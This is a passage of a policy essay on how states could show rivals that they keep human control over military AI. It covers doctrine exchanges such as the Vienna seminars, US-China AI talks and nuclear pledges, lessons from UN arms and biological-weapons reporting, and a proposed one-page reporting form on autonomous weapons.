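These figures would not include any weapon's name or a description of how it works. When the totals are very small, readers could still work out which weapon was approved, since a single approval in the year a well-known drone enters service is easy to link to that drone. Publishing three-year totals would mostly solve that problem.

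Publishing the figures should also take little work. The directive sends all requests for senior review to one Pentagon office, which could count them. It also says acquisition guidance must require staff to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The defence act for 2025 requires annual reports to Congress's defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. So the Pentagon ought to have most of the figures already, but they go to the committees, and foreign readers do not see them.

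No government seems to publish such counts. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would at least make the Pentagon record more. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the review process into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill was still pending on 22 October, when *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urged legislators to include robust limits. Even if the bill passes, a rival would benefit only from what Congress made public.

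How much a published count of refused weapons should reassure a rival depends on how easily the government could make it up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival thinks a ministry's weapons reviews are equally likely to be serious or a formality. It also thinks serious reviewers would have a 70% chance of refusing at least one weapon in five years, and careless ones a 20% chance. If the ministry truthfully reports a refusal in that period, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and the rival's belief that the reviews are serious rises from 50% to 78%.

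If 40% of the careless ministries with no refusal to report invented one, the share of careless ministries reporting a refusal would rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The ratio would fall to about 1.35, and the rival's belief would reach only 57%. Publishing a false count is riskier for the Pentagon than for a ministry without outside oversight, because members of Congress may have seen the real figures and could object. The same table would therefore be stronger evidence if it came from Washington than if it came from Beijing or Moscow.

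### Whether published rules can mislead

Critics of one-way openness can point to the waiver clause. A government could publish an impressive review process and then waive it in secret. A rival that relaxed because it believed the process still applied might be worse off than if it had read nothing.

This is a serious worry, but anyone who reads the directive's waiver clause knows that the deputy secretary can set the reviews aside, and that the likely reason is an urgent military need. A careful rival should therefore rely on the review process in peacetime but much less in a crisis, when it would most like to know what American drones can do. Secret waivers are only one way around the rules. The Pentagon could also put a weapon in an exempt category by describing its intended use loosely, or decide that a software update is not a substantial change. Outsiders would be no more likely to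 see these decisions than to see a waiver.

Defenders of publication reply that a written rule binds the government's own officials, however other countries interpret it. A programme manager who wants to field an autonomous weapon needs three senior signatures or a waiver from the deputy secretary, and anyone who proceeds without either has disobeyed an order. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, discuss how the June memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. If so, most of the enforcement has to come from within the military, where people are expected to follow written orders.

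The watchdog's October study supports both sides. Officials evidently can depart from written guidance, so the guidance did not constrain them very much. But auditors could identify the departures only because they had a text to compare the projects with, and they published what they found.

On balance, the defenders seem right about ordinary procurement in a country with auditors, an active legislature and a press that reads directives. Their case is weaker in wartime, and weaker still for a government whose officials answer to nobody outside the ministry. Governments can also rewrite their rules. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the rewrite would contain, and NOTUS reported about a week later that he had received no answer. Horowitz, who led the 2023 update, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new version, because he trusts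 the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions to use force into law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite in 90 days.

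## Exchanges of doctrine, among partners and between rivals

Military doctrine is the set of principles that guide how armed forces fight. In a doctrine exchange, officers from different countries present their doctrine to one another and take questions. Nobody has to answer questions from someone who only reads the doctrine. An American officer could ask a Chinese officer whether a weapon must have all five features in China's 2022 definition to count as unacceptable. The Chinese officer could ask for an example of a weapon that did not allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and ask who refused to approve it.

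Questions like these help officers to compare terms. If both delegations promise "human control", a short discussion may establish that one means approval of each strike and the other means a commander's choice of area. An officer who talks freely about missiles but avoids the subject of drones also reveals something, though perhaps only that the subject is secret. A false answer has to be consistent with what colleagues said last year and will say next year. But a well-briefed officer can still repeat a false account, and an honest one may not know how his own side's software works.

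### The Vienna seminars

The best precedent comes from the end of the Cold War. On 16 January 1990, military leaders from the 35 CSCE states met in Vienna to discuss their policies, forces and budgets. White House press secretary Fitzwater (1990) called the dialogue "unique in history" in *Statement Press Secretary Fitzwater Vienna Meeting*. President Bush sent General Colin Powell, the highest-ranking American officer, to give the first US presentation.

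The seminar ran until 5 February. Its subject, according to the CSCE, was doctrine "in relation to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces". That was a good choice because it let officers compare a government's stated doctrine with the forces it had built. The Warsaw Pact had declared in 1987 that its doctrine was defensive, and a Western officer could now ask a Soviet general why a defensive army needed so many tanks so far forward.

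The participants were pleased enough with the first seminar to plan a second for the following year. It had let senior officers of the two alliances meet directly and question each other's stated intentions. When MPs in London asked what it had meant for defence, the minister Archie Hamilton called it "an important and useful opportunity", as UK Parliament's *Military Doctrines Seminar* records.

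It is harder to tell whether anyone left Vienna with a different view of the other side. The favourable verdicts come from governments that took part, which had little reason to call the meeting a waste of time. Trust was also rising for other reasons. Fitzwater noted that the peoples of Eastern Europe had begun changing their governments only six months earlier, and a Polish or Czechoslovak general in January 1990 served a very different state from that of the previous summer. The seminar did not cause this change, though it may have helped Western officers to understand it.

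The officers could also check some of what they heard. Under the Stockholm rules, a government that doubted an account of Soviet manoeuvres could send inspectors to watch one of them. Participants in an exchange about human control of drones would have no such inspections, so they would have to rely much more on each other's answers.

The seminars continued for decades. The third lasted three days and, according to OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998), drew some 350 representatives of 54 states, including more than 30 chiefs of staff. The eighth, in February 2021, lasted two days. OSCE (2021) lists five sessions for about 350 officers and experts, on subjects from conventional deterrence to the effect of COVID-19 on doctrine. With so many people and so little time, few officers can have had the chance to press a reluctant colleague. The OSCE's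 secretary general, Helga Maria Schmid, nonetheless called the discussions "indispensable trust-building exercises". Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. No seminar could have prevented the invasion, but thirty years of them evidently failed either to make Russian intentions clear enough or to make them less hostile.

### The Political Declaration's plenary and working groups

The United States planned something similar for endorsers of the Political Declaration. Steene and Jenks describe the plan as "a regular dialogue among endorsing states", starting in early 2024. Akin Gump counted 161 participants at the only plenary, held on 19–20 March 2024 in College Park, Maryland. GovConExec reports that 46 endorsing countries sent delegates and 14 others came as observers.

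Breaking Defense reported that the agenda drew heavily on American practice. Delegates heard about the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and an online toolkit it had released the year before to guide its officials. The plenary was therefore more like a training course than like the Vienna seminar, where each side explained its own doctrine. A course was probably more useful to a small defence ministry that had never written an AI policy.

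The delegates then divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took the most technical measures: defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took training, appropriate care and the auditing of how systems are developed.
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

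These were sensible subjects. Testers from several countries could, for example, have agreed on how many trials a drone needs before troops use it, which would have given "appropriate and rigorous testing" some definite content. But no report, common format or list of agreed practices appears to be public. The endorsers did present their work at a UN side event. The programme promised "expert-level exchanges, sharing best practices, and capacity-building activities", and the UN Web TV recording lasts 72 minutes. A second plenary was due in 2025, but Washington stopped the process that year.

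A foreign ministry outside the group could therefore learn the names of the working groups, who led them and which measures they discussed, but not how any participant tests a weapon or whether any had changed a rule after hearing about others' practices.

Openness would have had limited value because the participants already trusted one another. Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, was proud that the endorsers were "not just the usual suspects", as DefenseScoop quoted him, and Bahrain's part in leading a group supports his claim. But Canada, for example, was not worried about Portugal's drones. China and Russia, whose drones worried the participants most, had not endorsed the declaration. Observer status might have been a way to bring one of them in, though nothing suggests that either became an observer.

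Exchanges among partners have some value for confidence-building. They let officials find out which questions are useful and which details they can safely share before they try an exchange with a rival. Partners are also more likely to answer truthfully, though they have the least to learn from answers that bear on trust.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and officials from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. No general led either delegation. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the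 Americans had staffed them.

Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed there to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the September meeting was the first official one devoted only to AI in Trump's second term.

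The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American team and met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Both men normally handle economic policy. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI discussion within consultations on economic and trade issues. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency", in a remark quoted by Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

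Trump and Xi approved the idea at the White House later that month. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the American account, in which the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to Lonergan, the American summary announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents, while the Chinese summary was vaguer about the arrangements but affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

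By November the plans had grown a little. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If officials did compare testing methods, it would be the closest the two rivals have come to exchanging doctrine on AI. But the models are mostly commercial, and learning how a laboratory tests a chatbot for dangerous abilities would not tell a Chinese officer how the US Navy tests an armed boat.

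The incident channel was also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. An official who receives a warning needs to know whom to contact, and the sender needs some confidence that the warning will not go straight to people planning to exploit the accident.

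Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and do not change the balance of AI power, so she judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. This seems right. They are promising as a way to ask questions after an accident, but they have not yet brought together the officers who write the rules for autonomous weapons.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

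The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent announced what sounded like a major commitment to human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of his interview, in which he described the agreement in several ways. He first said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that a human must be involved before either country launches a "major military operation".

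These are different promises. If the word "any" counts, a drone could not choose a single truck as a target without somebody's involvement, but if "major" counts, it probably could destroy the truck on its own, since one strike is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also a weak word, because a general who orders an offensive is involved in it even if software then picks every target.

Beijing's account contains neither version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as a call by Xi about AI in general and reports no agreement on military decisions. The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, since governments often leave things out of such accounts. But China could deny having promised anything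 specific, and no published text would contradict it.

More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A doctrine exchange would be a good way to clear this up. Two officers authorized to answer could settle in an afternoon whether the understanding covers a single drone strike. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives their staffs a good opportunity to ask.

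### Unofficial talks

Retired officials and academics can discuss subjects that governments avoid, because nobody has to treat what they say as policy. One group of American and Chinese security experts, whose work helps inform the official discussions, published proposals in September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they were concerned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, and that the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. They urged both governments to prepare for this.

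*Advancing human control of military AI* (Brookings, 2026) presents an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Such papers serve some of the same purpose as the Vienna seminars. A Chinese scholar can explain which English phrases seem like traps in Beijing, and an American can ask what a Chinese term covers.

The participants cannot speak for their armed forces, though, and may know little about the weapons those forces have. A Chinese expert with good official connections will also hesitate to depart from Beijing's position. Such talks can offer a draft that officials have already had time to consider. The talks' best material so far has concerned nuclear weapons, the only military subject on which an American and a Chinese president have jointly affirmed the need for human control.

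### The nuclear pledge

Western governments promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before the first REAIM summit. In 2022 the Biden administration's nuclear policy review committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The same year the British Ministry of Defence promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. In a paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), France joined both countries in promising human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use.

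The United States then tried to get all other states to adopt the language of the three-power paper by including that language in its February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration. The clause had been removed by November. The table also gives the later history.

| Date | Text | What it covers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US, British and French statements | Actions that inform a decision on nuclear use, as well as the decision | Three governments bound themselves politically |
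| February 2023 | US draft of the Political Declaration | The same | Removed by November 2023 |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint, Seoul | The same | 61 endorsers; China objected |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both presidents affirmed it |
| 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | Risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Adopted without support from any nuclear-armed state |
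| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways, A Coruña | Nothing on nuclear weapons | Neither China nor the United States endorsed |

Nobody outside a nuclear-armed state can check this promise. An inspector who traced how warnings reach a president and how orders reach a submarine would know what to attack to prevent a launch, so no government will allow such an inspection. A breach might not be discovered until after a missile was launched, and perhaps not even then.

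A promise to require human approval for nuclear launches is easy to believe because leaders have their own reasons to keep it. Few would want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them, whatever their rivals did. The temptation to cheat is much stronger with conventional drones, because a force that removes the approval step may win more engagements.

This also limits what the pledge can add. Suppose, with invented figures, that Washington was already 95% sure that China kept human control over nuclear use, and thought that 99% of governments with such control would affirm the principle if asked, as would 70% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, so an affirmation raises Washington's confidence only to 96%.

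### Why two presidents could agree when larger groups could not

China turned down the Blueprint because of its sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. About two months later, Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden in Lima. Xi is very unlikely to have changed his mind about it in that time.

The wording may partly explain China's choice. The Seoul text covered actions "critical to informing" a decision, which could include software that sorts radar data or recommends a response. In Lima, the presidents affirmed only the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Lonergan. A government could automate most of its warning system and still meet that standard. China's choice is consistent with wanting this freedom, but also with simply disliking a phrase that three Western nuclear powers had written.

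The bilateral and multilateral texts also had different audiences. A leader who makes a promise bilaterally gets the same promise back from the rival he most fears. In a multilateral text, he also makes it to dozens of governments that have no nuclear weapons and can offer no comparable promise in return, and any of them can later ask how he is keeping it.

Multilateral texts also face objections from two groups. Nuclear-armed states dislike conditions on their arsenals, while some other states fear that any such rule would legitimise the weapons. Wording that satisfies the first group will probably annoy the second. Biden and Xi avoided this problem because they needed only each other's agreement.

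The vote on Mexico's resolution 80/23 suggests that nuclear-armed states objected more to the forum than to the principle. The resolution called for disarmament bodies to urgently take up the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States, Britain and France, which had promised human control three years before. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government plans to automate its launch decisions.

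China has not been very consistent about forums. It recommended working through the UN at the first REAIM summit, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, but it did not support the UN resolution on the nuclear question. The United States currently takes a simpler position, against global regulation. Explaining its 2025 vote against the separate resolution on military AI, it warned against "creating a global governance regime", as quoted by Just Security. Trump rejected global regulation again on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Talks with one rival at a time suit that position much better than global forums do.

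### What the Lima affirmation changed

The affirmation produced no change in either country's forces that a foreign observer could see. It did not keep the Geneva channel open or create a legal obligation. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but still have not formally committed to renouncing them. The 2026 NPT review conference might have been a place to make that commitment, but it ended without any agreed document.

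The affirmation gave later negotiators something to build on. The experts' proposals of September 2026 start from it, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). Lonergan thinks Beijing's statement that month about keeping AI under human control echoes it. The principle therefore outlasted the administration that negotiated it, unlike the Political Declaration's working groups. Officials can now ask their counterparts what the agreed sentence means instead of arguing about whether to have one.

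The most useful question would be what happens before the decision. Perry World House argues that the military effects of AI come through organisations more than through any single model. In a crisis, they would come through the analysts who prepare a warning, the staff who shorten it and the software that both rely on. A president with a few minutes to act on a machine's mistaken warning would still control the decision in the sense that Biden and Xi affirmed.

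## Voluntary reports and what past schemes achieved

Unlike talks, which help only governments that agree to meet, a published report can reach every government, and readers can compare it with the previous year's. Both the Political Declaration and the 2026 REAIM text call for such information, but only in general terms, and they set no common format.

In their commentary on the declaration, Steene and Jenks do not explain what information a government should release. Some existing documents arguably count, such as the British directive on dependable AI. The American directive on autonomous weapons is more detailed, but it predates the final declaration by ten months, so it can hardly be a report on implementing the declaration. Because each government chooses its own subject, length and date, a foreign reader cannot easily compare two of these documents or notice that one is late.

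States have filed regular reports on other military matters for decades. The results give some idea of what reports on military AI could achieve.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up the Register in December 1991, after the Gulf War had persuaded governments that large build-ups of weapons could help to start wars. No state voted against it. *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024) explains that states are asked to report each year how many major weapons they exported and imported, by country and by seven categories ranging from battle tanks to missiles. A state that bought ten tanks of one type and fifteen of another from the same supplier need only write "25", although it may add the models in a remarks column.

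More than 120 states took part in the UN Register of Conventional Arms (UNROCA) twenty years ago, according to UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022). Wezeman and Wezeman, in *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, report that the number fell to 41 in 2021 and recovered to 70 in 2023. The latest figure, from UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), is 75 for 2025, or about 39% of UN members.

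The states that fail to report include several whose neighbours would most want the information. By the end of 2023, Saudi Arabia had never reported, Egypt had reported once, and Pakistan's most recent report covered 2015. Russia, the world's second-largest arms exporter at the time, did not report its transfers for 2022.

Outsiders can check a state's report on its arms transfers fairly well, because every transfer has two parties and both may report it. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, found that exporters' and importers' figures often do not match, and that states leave out important information. Their institute, SIPRI, also compares the reports with news coverage and official statements. The US report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but other public sources showed at least 17 more, including 12 for Qatar.

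That omission may not have been deliberate. The United States had filed no report the year before because of staffing problems, and it could hardly have expected to hide a dozen fighters that other public reports mentioned. But the omission shows that even an open government's return may be incomplete.

Viet Nam declared no transfers in 16 of the 23 years for which it reported, and Cambodia did so in all ten of its returns. These "nil" returns are useful if they are true, because they distinguish a state that bought nothing from one that did not answer. They are also very easy to file, and the UN now lets a state cover three years by ticking one box. A reader can test a nil return only by looking for a supplier that reported a sale to that state.

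The Register has had some success in making openness about arms sales normal. UNIDIR found that the 20 largest exporters, which account for about 98% of the trade by volume, had all published information on their exports through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty. Thirty years earlier, only a handful had. It is much harder to show that the Register led any government to buy fewer tanks or fear a neighbour less.

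States reveal far less about weapons they build themselves. Of the 70 returns for 2022, only four included purchases from national production and twelve covered the weapons a state already held. The same gap would be serious in a report on military AI, because the states that rivals fear most can write their own software. The Register covers armed drones, but its form has no field for who or what selects their targets.

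### Returns on spending, biology and missiles

The UN has also collected reports on military spending since the early 1980s. Participation peaked with 81 states reporting for 2001. It later fell as low as 30, then rose to 66 returns in 2025, according to UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026). Governments can choose between four forms, one of which requires only a single figure. A state using that form can report truthfully without showing rivals whether the money went on drones or pensions.

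The UN publishes the figures partly so that others will verify and analyse them, as UNODA's *Military Expenditures* explains. SIPRI does this and also makes its own estimates of what states spend. The United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, four of the five biggest spenders in 2022, did not report for that year. Honest reports can also be hard to compare. SIPRI warned in April 2026 that NATO's new spending targets could make it harder to distinguish military spending from other security spending.

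The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel to promises about AI, because a laboratory can do defensive or offensive work with much the same equipment and the convention has no inspectorate. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual forms. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives the current subjects:

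- research centres, laboratories and biological defence programmes;
- outbreaks of disease;
- publication of research;
- laws and regulations;
- past offensive and defensive programmes;
- vaccine factories.

Participation in the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures has risen for about a decade. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, from a membership that is now 189. CBW Events also reports broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to judge whether a state is complying. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, identify doubts about accuracy, restricted access to many returns and a "dearth of analysis". A false statement in a return is therefore less likely to be discovered than one in the arms Register.

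The returns the Soviet Union filed in the late 1980s did not disclose the huge secret biological weapons programme it was running at the time. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. The returns had let Moscow look cooperative, and readers could not check what it left out.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 is a non-binding text on ballistic missiles. More than 140 states subscribe to it, but China does not. Each year, subscribers outline their missile policy and declare how many launches they made in the previous year, though those without missiles have little to declare. Subscribers also notify one another before each launch. A few governments have satellites that can detect a launch, so they can tell whether a subscriber failed to announce one, but they can't check the policy outlines this way.

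### Whether a legal duty or a visit helps

Many governments ignore voluntary schemes, but compulsory reporting has also been incomplete. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to report their weapons exports and imports, using the Register's categories. The campaign group Control Arms calculated in its statement *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) that 68% of members had reported for 2024, but only 23% had filed a report with a meaningful level of transparency. Members may also restrict a report to other members, as about a third of those who had filed by late August 2022 had done.

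The duty to report probably helps, since the treaty's 68% reporting rate is higher than the Register's. But the comparison slightly overstates the duty's effect, because states that dislike reporting can stay out of the treaty. The duty also has not made the reports very informative.

The Vienna Document, which is not a treaty, has achieved much higher participation. It politically commits the OSCE's 57 states to exchange data on their forces and major weapons every year, and 51 took part in 2023. Unlike the arms Register, the exchange covers weapons that a state built itself. The data are not public, which probably makes it easier for states to be candid.

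Its members can also check the data by sending a team to a unit that another state has listed, to see whether the reported tanks and soldiers are there. The more units a state reports, the more of these visits it must accept, up to fifteen a year. Members can also request inspections of the kind the Stockholm Document introduced. A false figure in a Vienna return is therefore risky, because the government filing it does not know which unit a foreign team will visit.

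Like the Stockholm inspections, these visits would reveal little about software. A team at a drone unit could count drones and operators and perhaps watch a demonstration in which someone approves each strike, but the unit might operate differently in war.

Verification doesn't keep a state reporting either. Wezeman and Wezeman list Russia's failure to report to the OSCE among the most notable gaps of 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine. Its neighbours lost the data when they had most reason to want it. They could still learn something from the missing report, because nearly every other state filed one. A missing report to the UN Register is much less informative, because most states don't report in any given year.

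### Why governments reveal so little

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments face a trade-off between transparency and security. To reassure a rival, a state has to let it see enough to detect cheating. But what the rival sees may also help it win a war, since inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn where its gates are.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Suppose the two make a deal under which the watching state has to rely on its own intelligence. Leaving out a discount for later gains, the deal can hold only if

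*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is how much more the deal is worth to the two parties together than its collapse, and it sets the largest reward the rival could offer for compliance. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

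With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 5, G = 12 and k = 0.1, the profit from cheating is 1.1. If the rival has only a 5% chance of detecting an effort, the expected loss is 0.145 × 5, or about 0.7, which is less than the profit. The deal becomes possible once the chance of detection reaches about 13%.

Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when a state has succeeded in arming, which is why λ appears on the left. This assumption is reasonable for a nuclear test but not for a drone whose owner has secretly removed the approval step. If success can stay secret, exposure depends on detection alone, and the chance of detection has to reach 22% in this example. A promise of human control would therefore need more openness than their model implies.

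A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors or filing reports, but at some point the rival learns so much that it would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. If that happens before τ is high enough, no deal works. Coe and Vaynman apply this argument to voluntary reports too, because a reader can draw conclusions from them that the government never intended.

The historical cases fit the argument well. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which foreign spies could count without the owner's help.

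A candid report on military AI could endanger the state that published it. If an air force published how long its operators take to approve a strike and how many of them are on duty, an enemy could work out how many targets would overwhelm them. Test results would show which weather or camouflage causes the software to make errors. Yet these details would best show whether people exercise real judgment. Governments are much more likely to publish the name of the official in charge, because it gives an attacker nothing useful.

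Secrecy explains less about why some states stop reporting altogether. In South East Asia, nine of the eleven states filed a return to the arms Register for 2002, but only Singapore did so for 2020. Officials from the region told Wezeman and colleagues about administrative difficulties. The request usually arrives in February for a May deadline, several agencies have to agree on the figures, and the person who knew how to fill in the form has often moved to another job. When these states did report imports, they usually gave more detail than the UN required, which suggests they were not afraid of openness.

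The trade-off probably explains why strong military powers submit reports with little detail, while a lack of staff explains many of the missing reports. A better-designed form can help states that are short of staff, but it can do very little about the trade-off.

### A one-page report on military AI

The 2026 REAIM text suggests that military academies could help share information, but it does not specify what a report would contain. The form below would fit on one page and leaves out test results, reaction times and details of how any weapon works. It covers only weapons that can select their own targets, because a report that also covered payroll software would be long and would not interest a rival.

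| Entry | What the government would write | Could an outsider cross-check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible official | Post, name and contact details | Yes, by getting in touch |
| 2. Rules in force | Title and date of each policy, with any change since last year | Yes, if the texts are public |
| 3. Weapons in service | Types that can select their own targets | Partly, from arms fairs, parades and wreckage |
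| 4. Form of human control | For each type, whether a person approves each strike, supervises, or only sets limits beforehand | Hardly ever |
| 5. Transfers | Number of such weapons exported and imported, by country | Yes, against the other country's return |
| 6. Senior reviews | Number of approvals, refusals and waivers | Only where legislators or auditors see the real figures |
| 7. Training | Number of operators who finished a course that covers automation bias | Partly, from recruitment and budgets |
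| 8. Testing | Month and place of major trials, without results | Partly, from satellite images and closed airspace |
| 9. Incidents | Number of times a weapon acted outside its intended use | Partly, when there are victims or witnesses |
| 10. Exchanges | Visits and seminars held with other states | Yes, with the other participants |

Entry 4 would interest a rival most, and it is the hardest to check. Accurate answers to the other entries do not help much, because a government that wanted to deceive would tell the truth wherever others could catch it lying. Still, a government completing the entry would have to say which form of control it meant. If a ministry had written "approves each strike" beside a named drone, and investigators later found a wreck with no means of receiving commands, the ministry would have trouble explaining the difference.

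Entry 5 borrows the most useful feature of the arms Register, which is that importers can check what exporters report. A country that imports a drone has engineers who study its controls, so it would know if the exporter had described them wrongly, but it might not say so for fear of annoying its supplier. Like the Register, the entry would miss weapons built under licence in the buyer's country. It would also miss a software update, made after delivery, that let an ordinary drone choose targets.

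Each entry should have a box for "none" and another for "withheld", because a blank could mean that a state has no such weapons, that it will not discuss them or that an official ran out of time. "Withheld" would be no more reassuring than a blank, but it would let a government protect a secret without lying. A rival would also notice if a government switched to "withheld" after five years of answering.

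A short form also has drawbacks. CBW Events describes a long argument among members of the bioweapons convention about whether simpler forms would bring in more returns or only make each one less valuable. Japan has promoted a sensible compromise: states begin with the forms they can complete and add the others later. A new reporter on military AI could start with entries 1 and 2, which a small ministry could fill in within a day.

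Negotiators would also try to shape the form to embarrass one another. Russia has proposed that the bioweapons forms also cover military biomedical work that a state carries out on another state's territory, a proposal that seems aimed mainly at the United States. States with few autonomous weapons would probably want an AI form to include a lot of detail about such weapons, while the states that make them would not.

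A government that wanted to begin sooner could use existing UN reports without anyone else's consent. Following advice from an expert group in 2013, the UN already encourages states with military space activities to include that spending in the remarks on their spending reports. States can also describe their doctrine there. An endorser of the Political Declaration could add a paragraph on military AI in the same place, or use the remarks column of the arms Register to state whether the drones it exported need an operator's approval.

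### What reporting does at home

Many supporters of reporting would accept that rivals will doubt the reports, but they argue that compiling them is useful anyway. CBW Events makes this case for the bioweapons forms. An official who has to list every relevant laboratory finds out whether the government knows about them all. Ministries that rarely discuss the subject have to talk to one another, and the gaps in their answers show where they need help.

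The argument should apply at least as well to military AI. A navy, an air force and a procurement agency may each buy software that selects targets, under different names and with different tests. An official who had to fill in entry 3 every spring would need a list of all these systems, and a minister needs the same list to oversee them. The form would also give the official a reason to ask difficult questions, such as why a weapon had been in service for a year without a training course.

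CBW Events describes what reporting can do but does not measure how often it does so. The arms Register provides some discouraging evidence about whether reporting becomes a habit. Indonesia filed 16 returns for the years up to 2008 and none for the next 14 years. Interviewees in the region said that some colleagues had personally pushed for reporting, and that knowledge of earlier returns was sometimes unavailable after staff moved. A few years of reports on AI may not create a lasting routine either.

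Practical help seems to increase participation. The bioweapons convention has a support unit, with an authorised staff of four, and most of its members in the Middle East have named a national contact point. Returns have exceeded 100 a year since 2023, and the unit introduced a new electronic system in 2024. Participation in both UN schemes rose in 2023 after UNODA made special efforts to encourage it, including workshops. South East Asian officials said they would prefer training in much smaller groups, even one to one. UNIDIR also advises addressing each state's particular problems and letting one report satisfy several commitments.

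The domestic benefits would also vary by country. A small endorser with no inventory of its military software would learn a lot from its first report, while the Pentagon, which already has an office for senior reviews, would probably learn less. In a country where the military decides what civilian officials may know, the official filling in the form could copy what the general staff supplied, and neither the government nor its rivals would be better informed.

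## Rules of conduct that rivals can observe

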